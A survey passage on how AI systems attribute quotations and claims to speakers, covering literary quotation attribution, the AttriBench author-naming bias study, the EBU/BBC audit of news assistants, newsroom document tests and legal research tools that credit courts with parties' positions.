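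BookNLP first finds the mentions in the novel (names, pronouns and descriptions of people) and groups those that seem to refer to the same character. The new system then computes a score, *s*(*q*, *m*), for each quotation *q* and each mention *m* in the same window of text. It attributes the quotation to the character that the highest-scoring mention refers to.

Training adjusts the model to raise the scores of mentions that refer to the true speaker. The right mentions' share of the total is

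p(q) = sum of e^s(q, m) over the right mentions / sum of e^s(q, m) over all mentions

and training tries to reduce the loss, L(q) = −log p(q). Suppose Elizabeth is speaking, and the window contains "Elizabeth" with a score of 2, "she" (meaning Elizabeth) with a score of 1, and "Jane" with a score of 0. Then p is 0.91 and the loss is 0.09. If "Jane" also scored 2, p would fall to 0.58 and the loss would rise to 0.55.

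Earlier systems used this kind of scoring on one quotation at a time, which Michel, Attali and Epure call direct scoring. In their alternative, joint scoring, the encoder processes a window of up to 2,000 tokens once. The system scores all the quotations in that window against all its mentions, and training minimises their average loss. They compared the two methods on the original 22 novels, always testing on novels they had not used to train the system:

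| System | All | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 78.5 | 98.6 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| Direct scoring | 92.6 | 98.9 | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| Joint scoring | 94.5 | 99.3 | 95.5 | 89.3 |

(Llama-3's overall score differs slightly from the earlier one because the two were averaged differently.) Joint scoring took an average of 0.43 seconds per novel, excluding BookNLP's preparatory work, compared with 400 to 2,800 seconds for Llama-3.

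The largest gain over direct scoring, 3.9 points, was on anaphoric quotations. For example, "she said" may follow a quotation a page after the speaker's name last appeared, when the narrator has since mentioned another woman. To identify the speaker correctly, the system needs similar vectors for "she" and the speaker's name, and a different one for the other woman.

Michel, Attali and Epure found that before any training on dialogue, ModernBERT's vectors for two mentions of the same character are more alike than those for different characters, even when the mentions are far apart. Training with direct scoring partly undid this. Vectors for different characters were then more alike the further apart the mentions were, and at long distances they were nearly as similar as vectors for the same character.

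Joint scoring mostly avoided the problem, probably because it trains on a whole conversation at once. If Elizabeth and Jane are talking, a single set of vectors has to work for both women's quotations, so training has to separate their mentions throughout the window. When training uses one quotation at a time, nearby clues are often enough to identify the speaker. Accuracy was higher where the vectors separated the true speaker's mentions more clearly from everyone else's (a correlation of 0.85). This supports the explanation, but it is only a correlation, and Michel, Attali and Epure call the explanation plausible rather than proven.

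Joint scoring with 500-token windows was 92.7% accurate, so a wider window helps only a little. A bigger problem is that the speaker may not appear in the window. *GraphLit* (2026), which describes a system that uses learned character profiles, calls such quotations unanswerable. Even with 2,000-token windows, BookNLP found no usable mention of the true speaker for 2% of quotations. In an earlier study with less context, the figure was 20%.

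### What the novel scores leave out

All these systems had help they would not get with an ordinary document. When Michel and colleagues left out the character list, Llama-3 often gave names that were hard to match to a character. They therefore describe their results as an upper bound for a system that also has to build the list. Joint scoring uses the same list to clean up BookNLP's groups of mentions. *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels* (Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues, 2023) divides the full job into four parts: finding the characters, linking mentions to them, finding the quotations and naming the speakers. The scores above mostly measure the last part.

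Michel, Attali and Epure also ran a more realistic test on the openings of books in the LitBank collection, without a character list. Joint scoring reached an F1 of 77.5%, compared with 68.1% for the original BookNLP. This F1 measures how well a system groups quotations by speaker, so it isn't directly comparable with the 94.5%. The main results excluded minor characters, but that made less difference, since joint scoring still got 92.3% of those characters' quotations right.

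The more important limit for layered sources is that the corpus gives each quotation only one speaker. In *Persuasion*, Mrs Smith tells Anne Elliot that Nurse Rooke said Anne was to marry Mr Elliot, and that the nurse "had had it from Mrs Wallis herself". Anne replies that the story is untrue. The attribution chain is ⟨narrator, Mrs Smith, Nurse Rooke, Mrs Wallis⟩, but a system that answers "Mrs Smith" is scored as fully correct. The corpus can record Nurse Rooke and Mrs Wallis only as people the quotation mentions, the same way it records Mr Elliot, who is not a source for any of it.

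Reported speech without quotation marks does not count. Late in *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr. Bennet refuses to visit Mr. Bingley, and his wife "represented to him how absolutely necessary such an attention would be". This paraphrases her argument, so the system never has to attribute the opinion to anyone. Most of the reported statements in Pareti's news collection were paraphrases like this one. The novel corpus does include some thoughts, however, such as the one about books without pictures that Lewis Carroll follows with "thought Alice".

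Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe special labels for first-person narrators, groups who speak in unison and speakers whom nobody could identify, but their paper has no rule for letters or for stories within stories. Both occur in the corpus. Mr. Darcy writes Elizabeth a letter that fills most of a chapter, and in *The Sign of the Four* Jonathan Small tells Holmes and Watson a long story in which he quotes other people. Annotators could credit the quoted words to Small or to the people he quotes, but a single speaker label cannot record both.

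Other annotators have tried to deal with this. *Annotation Guidelines for RiQuA* (Papay and Padó, 2020) includes a section on narrative levels. RiQuA is a smaller collection of 19th-century literature that also covers indirect speech, and neither the Llama-3 study nor the joint-scoring study used it.

On the casebook page, the equivalent of the novel task would be to pick, from a list of the five speakers, the one who said the only sentence in quotation marks. Current models can very likely do that. The novel scores do not measure whether models would also notice that Doyle was repeating the sentence, or that Harmon rejected it.

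### Naming an author from memory

In the experiments on novels, the answer is usually somewhere in the text. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested models on quotations where the answer is not provided. Their benchmark, AttriBench, gives a model a quotation of 5 to 30 words without its source or a list of candidates, so the model has to recognise the quotation or guess.

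The researchers wanted to know whether models recognise some groups of authors more often than others. Models do better with famous authors, and in the researchers' initial collection of 500,000 quotations, White men were more famous on average than other groups. The researchers therefore balanced the groups by fame, measured as the number of Google results for an author's name. For each author in the smallest group, they found one with a similar number of results in each of the other groups, and took the same number of quotations from each.

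This produced two datasets. One has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Race and gender labels came from Wikidata or, where it had none, from two language models that had to agree. A manual check of 200 authors found two with wrong labels.

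Berman and colleagues asked 11 models two kinds of question about quotations. In the direct prompt, they asked for the author. In the indirect prompt, they asked the model to "briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written", which left it free to name the author or not. They asked each question twice, once with the quotation alone and once with five quotations and their authors attached, including the quotation in question and its author.

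Given the direct prompt and only the quotation, GPT-5.1 named the right author 26.7% of the time on the first dataset and 22.6% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. At least six of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, scored below 10%. Current assistants can probably do better, since newer models are available and Berman and colleagues allowed no web search and turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level.

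The gaps between groups were large for scores this low. In the first dataset, GPT-5.1 and Claude were about 10 points more accurate for White men than for any other group. In the second, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino authors. Fame should not explain the gaps, because the groups were matched on it. The White men's quotations also don't seem to appear online with their names more often. In a sample of 3,188 quotations, searches for the exact words together with the author's name returned similar numbers of results for all four groups.

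Models also left authors out more often when the authors were not White men. These are the percentages of answers to the indirect prompt that named no author (quotation alone) or did not name the right one (author supplied):

| Model and input | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, quotation alone | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, quotation alone | 54.4 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
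| Llama 4 Maverick, quotation alone | 29.1 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.1, author supplied | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, author supplied | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, author supplied | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 |

Berman and colleagues call this suppression, but the word fits some of the results better than others. A model that does not recognise a quotation is right to name nobody, particularly when the question did not ask for a name. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the gap between groups almost disappeared when they were given the author's name, so it probably reflected which authors they recognised. To save money, Berman and colleagues ran these two on only 1,200 quotations in that setting. The word fits Llama 4 Maverick better, because it was given the name each time and still left out or got wrong a quarter of the Black women.

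The wording of the question mattered too. All the prompts asked for at most one sentence, which may have led models to drop the name. When Berman and colleagues added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the indirect prompt and supplied the author's name, all 11 models were close to perfect for every group.

Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, argue that scholars should do this work themselves. A citation gives credit, places a claim within existing research, and lets readers check it. A scholar who cites a famous figure instead of the original source credits the wrong person and shows a limited grasp of the field. They say such errors do the most harm to underrepresented researchers, whose work already receives fewer citations than it should. They also argue that a model cannot be held accountable, so researchers must take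 responsibility for every claim in text a model helped write.

Radu and Rocher made this case in a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, two months before AttriBench appeared. AttriBench supports their worry about who loses credit, although it tests short quotations, not research findings. Their point about responsibility doesn't depend on how well models score, because someone would still have to answer for the remaining mistakes.

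AttriBench also suggests that giving the model the author's name before asking for it is a partial remedy. The answer will then be only as accurate as the record the name came from. When Berman and colleagues checked 200 of their own quotations by hand, two had the wrong author.

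## News answers from AI assistants

To answer a question about the news, an assistant has to find articles, work out who is speaking in them, and report those people's words or views. In mid-2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked how well four assistants did this. Of the answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a serious problem with the quotation's wording or speaker. Some answers also presented one person's opinion as fact, or as the view of the broadcaster that had reported it.

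### How the broadcasters ran the test

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results of a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, participants from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question followed an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

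Then 271 journalists rated the answers for accuracy, quotations, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, opinions the assistant had added, and context. The journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer, according to *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), an article by DW, one of the participating broadcasters. An issue was "significant" if it had a material effect, such as potentially misleading the reader. Project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, which would have removed false alarms but was less likely to catch errors that the first journalist had missed.

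Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

The sourcing figure mostly measures whether assistants cite the right document, not whether they name the right speaker. An answer could fail because it had no links, or because the linked page did not contain the claim. The figure also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants together.

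In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster as its source, with phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources", but gave no link to support this. No other assistant did so in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the instruction to use the broadcaster's sources by merely naming the broadcaster. If so, the problem may be rarer among ordinary users, who seldom give such an instruction.

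### Quotations

The journalists checked whether the quoted words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right person, and gave a single rating for both. These are the results for the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation:

| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
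| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |
| All | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% |

The journalists chose "don't know" for the remaining answers. They found at least a minor fault in 40% of the answers with quotations, and only about a third of Gemini's were free of faults. Copilot did best, but it also quoted people least often.

The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, had called the deal "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed those words to President Volodymyr Zelensky. This is the clearest failure to track a speaker among the study's examples, because the page ChatGPT cited named Svyrydenko. A program that only checked whether the quoted words appeared on the cited page would have missed the error.

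Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT replied that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described Trump's measures as a "stupid trade war". Radio-Canada's journalist found no source for that phrase. Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The journalist thought the mistake probably came from those reports.

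In the news reports, "stupid" was Trudeau's word and "trade war" was the journalists', but ChatGPT put both inside the quotation marks. It may have altered the quotation because it failed to separate two speakers within one sentence. The wording may also have shifted in translation, since Radio-Canada asked its questions in French and the EBU's report gives everything in English.

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer contained three faulty quotations. Two of them, attributed to the Unite trade union and a city council spokesperson, were not in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else. The third distorted a real statement by Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham. She had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000", but Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic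 pay reductions" of that amount. Perplexity also changed "with no mitigation" to "without any compensation", which is a narrower complaint.

The EBU labels the Graham quotation altered and the other two fabricated, and the errors probably arose in different ways. The Graham quotation follows the original phrase by phrase, like a paraphrase put in quotation marks. The other two have no known original, so they aren't evidence that Perplexity lost track of who said what.

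The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, makes the same distinction and adds two categories: quotations with a wrong or misleading speaker, and quotations without quotation marks. The description of a speaker can be misleading even when the assistant has the right person. For example, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" in an answer about why Zelensky does not wear suits, without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

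### What the 12% measures

The study gives no separate count for each kind of quotation error. ChatGPT's mistake about Svyrydenko and its mistake about Trudeau would both lower the same rating, so nobody can work out from the 12% how often assistants named the wrong speaker. (The Birmingham answer isn't in the 12% at all, because the BBC added that question to the shared list.)

The figure is also a percentage of answers, not of quotations. Suppose ten answers contain four quotations each, and one of the 40 quotations is wrong. 10% of the answers have a problem, but only 2.5% of the quotations do. If all four quotations in that answer were wrong, the figure for answers would still be 10%. An assistant that puts more quotations in each answer has more chances to get one wrong, so part of the gap between Copilot and Gemini could come from how much they quote. The published figures don't include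 the number of quotations in each answer.

Broadcasters probably also differed in how strictly they rated answers. The share of answers with significant quotation issues ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 25% at another. The EBU warns against comparing broadcasters, because each rated only about 120 answers and differences in language, websites and judgment could all have affected the results. Journalists misquote people as well, and the study has no human baseline to show whether readers would find fewer faulty quotations in ordinary news articles.

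The judges had a stake in the outcome, since they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using. CBC/Radio-Canada was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against any one of them, but not against assistants in general. Still, the main examples rest on facts that don't depend on anyone's attitude to AI, such as whether LRT's page named Svyrydenko.

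### Opinions that lose their speaker

Journalists also rated whether each answer made clear what was opinion and whose opinion it was. They found significant issues in 6% of all answers, with little difference between the assistants. The examples include both lost attribution and wrong speakers:

| Assistant | What the answer said | Whose claim it was | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. | Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician, in an interview | Lost attribution |
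| Copilot | US tariffs match those that other countries apply. | The White House, which several economists had contradicted | Lost attribution |
| Copilot | An analysis by ZDFheute found that climate change had raised the risk of fires around Los Angeles. | Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London | Wrong speaker |
| Gemini | According to VRT NWS, the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. | Tom Simonts, a financial economist | Wrong speaker |
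| Gemini | SVT is among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán. | Other people, whose criticism SVT had reported | Wrong speaker |

In the last three rows, the assistant credited a broadcaster (ZDF, VRT or SVT) with a view that the broadcaster had only reported. It stopped at the outermost speaker in the attribution chain, as the models in Murzaku and Rambow's experiment often did. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have made the mistake more likely here, because it put that broadcaster's name in the question.

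This mistake is serious for public broadcasters, many of which have a duty to be impartial. Sweden's SVT called the Orbán answer "deeply troubling". The Dutch broadcaster NOS worried that people would doubt its impartiality if assistants presented the claims of politicians and climate experts as facts NOS had reported.

Assistants sometimes credited a broadcaster with a view that nobody had expressed. ChatGPT attributed to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF the claim that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, but RTBF had used neither adjective. Of the 2,221 answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting, 6% had significant issues of this kind. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about a salute on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not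 made one.

Radio France asked Gemini the same question and got an answer with a longer chain of attribution. Gemini credited a Wikipedia page with the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a *Le Monde* article that only subscribers could read. Gemini left out the media outlets, and a reader without a subscription who checked the page could have traced the claim no further than those unnamed outlets.

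Gemini's answer also quoted a Radio France segment as evidence without mentioning that the segment was satire, a problem that checking names would not catch. The quotation was slightly wrong, but an exact one would still have misled readers.

Few users would notice any of this. Some journalists reported that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours.

### Whether the assistants have improved

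The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. As Owen (2025) reported, it gave the same four assistants access to its website, asked them to use BBC articles where possible, and had BBC journalists review the answers. The BBC's results from the two rounds, about six months apart, show improvement on every measure the EBU compared:

| Significant issues in BBC answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
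|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall in opinion problems is encouraging for the question of who said what, but the comparison has no separate figure for quotations. The samples were also small (362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one), so the six-point change in accuracy could be due to chance.

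The questions may have been easier in the later round. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. On the other hand, the later round used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the earlier one used paid versions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

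All these models are now old. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity did not disclose their models. By the time the results came out in October 2025, ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.

The study does not seem to have been repeated in 2026. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the 45% figure was still in use when the EBU made its case at a UN event in Geneva in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in an annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

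Chatbots did better in a more recent test, but on a different task. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. An assistant can pass this test by recognising that a claim is false, without working out who made it, so the result doesn't show whether newer assistants would still confuse Svyrydenko with Zelensky.

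In their public replies, the companies said little about quotations. Reuters said it had asked them for comment, but its article, *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows*, carried only their earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce false output. Perplexity claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes had 93.9% factual accuracy, but the broadcasters tested the default version, not that mode. DW repeated a February 2025 statement in which OpenAI said it supported publishers through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution".

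### When a reporter supplies the documents

The broadcasters could not always tell whether an assistant had misread an article or failed to find the right one. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, reduced this uncertainty by giving AI tools a fixed set of documents, as a reporter might when researching a story. The 300 documents were about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Such documents contain many nested sources, such as senators quoted in news stories and witnesses quoted in court filings.

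Hagar and colleagues tested three tools in July and August 2025:

- ChatGPT, using GPT-5 through a paid subscription, which searched the uploaded documents for relevant passages.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set.
- NotebookLM, a Google product that also retrieves passages and attaches citations to its answers.

The study used five requests, ranging from a broad one for the main arguments in favour of a ban to a narrow one about testimony and data in particular court cases. Gemini and NotebookLM were given each request with 10, 100 and 300 documents, and produced 15 answers each. ChatGPT could hold no more than 100 documents, so it produced only 10.

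One of the three researchers then read every answer sentence by sentence and marked hallucinations, meaning statements that the documents did not support. The researcher used an existing classification to label each hallucination by type and as mild, moderate or alarming. Many did not fit any of its specific types, so the researcher looked for recurring patterns among them.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Errors tended to occur together, and Gemini's faulty answers averaged four each. Half of the errors were moderate and 14% were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the cited document.

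The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong, though several errors involved invented quotations. More often, they added unsupported remarks about a document, such as that its author had written it for a general audience, or turned someone's opinion into a general statement. They presented a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed fact, and repeated without attribution concerns that a news article had attributed to a source. Some answers hedged with "is seen as" but did not say who saw it that way. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift", which is the same error as lost attribution.

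The drift occurred in tools that searched the documents and in one that received all of them in its prompt, so poor retrieval probably isn't the only cause. The drift also occurred with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger than the models in the broadcasters' study.

It is much less clear how common the drift is. The paper doesn't report how many of the errors were of this kind. Nobody repeated the coding independently, so there is no measure of agreement like the one for FactBank. NotebookLM gave two faulty answers out of 15, against ten out of 25 for the other tools combined, a gap that could be due to chance. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional and say the sample is too small to establish precise error rates.

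They recommend that newsrooms choose tools that require citations. Citations should help reporters find the relevant passage, but a tool can cite the right document and still leave out the speaker, as with the casebook page. They also give reporters advice that addresses this more directly, which is to ask who specifically made each claim and whether the document argues the point or only mentions it.

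### Two publishing incidents

Mistakes like these can also reach readers under a human author's name. *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2026) described how Peter Vandermeersch, a senior journalist at the European publisher Mediahuis, had published invented quotations in his newsletter. One post, about the magazine's own issue on the future of journalism, quoted eight people, including the writer of the article, but none of the quotations came from that issue. Menno van den Bos, the freelance journalist who discovered the problem, could not find the quotations anywhere else either. He found that 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts contained quotations that AI or somebody else had made up. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

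Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and trusted the summaries. He said he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented the words as paraphrases. If that is true of some of the posts, they resemble the Graham quotation, with a summary's wording presented as a speaker's. But CJR objects that the quotations in the post about its issue could not have been paraphrases, because there was nothing to paraphrase. In that post, the AI tool or Vandermeersch supplied words that no speaker in the source had said, which is a different error from confusing the speakers in a layered source.

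Steven Rosenbaum's book, which also caused trouble in 2026, does involve layers, because it credited words from an interview to the interviewee's written work. Unlike the Mediahuis quotations, these were real quotations credited to the right person, but the book gave the wrong source. That error matters because an interviewer's questions shape what the other person says, whereas an author writing alone chooses the subject and can revise every sentence. A reader who looked for the quotation in the written work would not find it and might wrongly conclude that somebody had made it up.

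## Court opinions and case records

A court opinion repeats the arguments of both sides, the decisions of other courts and sometimes the objections of dissenting judges, but only part of the opinion is law. In a 2024 test, three commercial legal research tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Some of those answers presented a defendant's statement, or a decision that a higher court had overturned, as the court's ruling. The researchers did not count how often the tools made this kind of mistake. In a November 2026 test on Dutch judgments, software was worse at identifying the parties' claims than any other part of the judgment.

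### Which parts of an opinion are law

Programs that analyse judgments often begin by sorting the sentences. *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts the outcomes of Indian appeals, uses seven labels: facts, rulings by lower courts, arguments, statutes, precedents, the reasons for the decision, and the ruling itself. If several judges heard the case, the published text may also include concurrences and dissents. In a common-law country such as India, Canada or the United States, these parts have very different authority:

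| Part | Whose position it is | Does it bind other courts? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The court's account, often drawn from the parties or the trial court | No, but it helps to show which later cases are similar |
| Arguments | One of the parties | No |
| Ruling below | The court whose decision is under appeal | Not if this court overturns it |
| Quoted precedent | An earlier court | Only if it did already |
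| Holding | The majority of this court | Yes, lower courts in the same system |
| Concurrence | A judge who agrees with the outcome but writes separately | Usually not |
| Dissent | A judge who disagrees with the outcome | No |

A holding is the court's answer to a legal question it had to settle to decide the case. Other remarks by the majority, called dicta, may persuade later courts but do not bind them. An argument gains no authority from appearing in an opinion, because courts describe arguments to respond to them and may describe the losing one at length. On the casebook page, for example, Harmon's decision includes his rejection of Doyle's account but not the account itself.

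A dissent is easy to mistake for a holding because a judge writes it in the same style as the majority opinion and it appears under the same case name. It sets out what that judge thinks the court should have decided, so a lawyer who cites it as the ruling may report the opposite of what the court decided.

One exception is *United States v. Haymond* (2019), in which four justices of the US Supreme Court signed one opinion, four dissented, and the ninth agreed with the outcome for narrower reasons. Lower courts generally treat the ninth justice's concurrence as the holding.

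A court can also replace its own holding. US federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three judges. The court can then rehear a case en banc, with all or many of its judges, and overrule the panel. The panel's opinion stays in the databases under the same court's name, so a research tool has to identify who is speaking and whether that view has since been overruled.

### The 2024 test of legal research tools

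In *Hallucination-Free*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three RAG products sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The Lexis and Westlaw tools search court decisions, statutes and other legal material. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles and guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

The researchers put 202 questions to each tool between March and May 2024:

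- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 depended on the place or the date, such as questions about overturned cases.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.

They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not later pick the ones that the tools got wrong.

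Legally trained reviewers then checked by hand whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether the cited sources supported it. Suppose a tool answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, and incomplete if it cites nothing. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it counts as a hallucination even though the statement is true. False statements also count as hallucinations, and refusals count as incomplete. Another reviewer independently labeled 48 of the answers, and the labels matched 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

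| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it often didn't answer. When it gave a complete answer, it was wrong almost as often as it was right.

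Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement, so part of the gap in their hallucination rates may reflect length, as with the news assistants that quoted more people. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they warn that the rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

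The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could look for the causes of each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. A better search engine would therefore probably have fixed fewer than half of Westlaw's mistakes. These causes are uncertain because the researchers could not see which passages of each document the model had received.

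### Rulings credited to the wrong court or party

Magesh and colleagues published ten examples of Westlaw's hallucinations. In at least five of them, the tool credited a court with a position that belonged to somebody else:

| Case | What Westlaw credited to the court | Whose position it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | Users of the online game Second Life have full intellectual property protection for what they create. | Linden, the defendant |
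| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | A federal law on supervision after prison is unconstitutional. | The defendant, whose argument the court rejected |
| *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington* | Using the interest on clients' money for charity automatically counts as taking their property. | A panel that the en banc court overruled |
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | Patients cannot recover for the emotional harm of a misdiagnosis without a physical injury. | The trial court, which the Alaska Supreme Court reversed |
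| *Doo v. Packwood* | A ban on running a grocery store in a building may be unenforceable. | The trial court, which the appeals court reversed |

The *Bragg* error is the simplest. The opinion contains the sentence "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection." Westlaw's answer kept the verb "recognize" and most of the content, but replaced Linden with the court. The passage the tool cited included the speaker and the cue, "announced", so the tool misread one nested source in one sentence. It is the same kind of mistake as attributing Trurit's claim about its routers to the journalist.

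Magesh and colleagues give two possible explanations for the *Winter Rose* error. Westlaw may have mistaken the defendant's argument for the court's ruling, or it may have misread the court's discussion of *Haymond*, in which the Supreme Court had objected to one application of one subsection of the law. The second mistake would have confused two courts and also turned a narrow ruling into a broad one. The published answer does not show which happened.

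In the *Washington* case, the tool attributed the holding to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. That name applies to both the panel and the en banc court, so a program that only compared names would have missed the mistake. To avoid it, the tool had to distinguish the two decisions and account for the later one replacing the earlier.

Lexis+ AI made similar mistakes. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case and implied that a Judge Ellis had made the decision under appeal. Judge Brinkema had written that opinion, which discussed an earlier decision by Ellis. In another answer, the tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land, but the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down that law in the very case the tool cited.

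The researchers say the tools struggle to distinguish a litigant's arguments from a court's holding, but their table of causes has no category for this mistake. The *Bragg* answer, for instance, falls under reasoning errors. The five cases therefore show that a leading product made this mistake, but not what share of the hallucinations it accounts for.

The companies' marketing did not clearly cover mistakes like these. In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG cut Westlaw's hallucinations "to nearly zero", apparently meaning invented cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that, by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations.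 All five Westlaw answers in the table would also pass, because the cases exist. A lawyer would have to open each case and read the surrounding text to find the error.

### Separating the parties from the court

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the current versions of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. Both have had time to move to much stronger models, so the 2024 rates are weak evidence of what lawyers get today. More recent studies test parts of the same skill, mostly on small or freely available models.

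In *It Depends on the Task*, Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026) examined whether software can distinguish the parties' claims from the court's findings. A law professor and a doctoral student labelled 8,391 sentences from 100 Dutch judgments as facts, submissions (the parties' positions and formal procedural steps), the court's reasoning, the court's decision, or none of these. On a separate 20 judgments that both labelled, they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.96 depending on the label.

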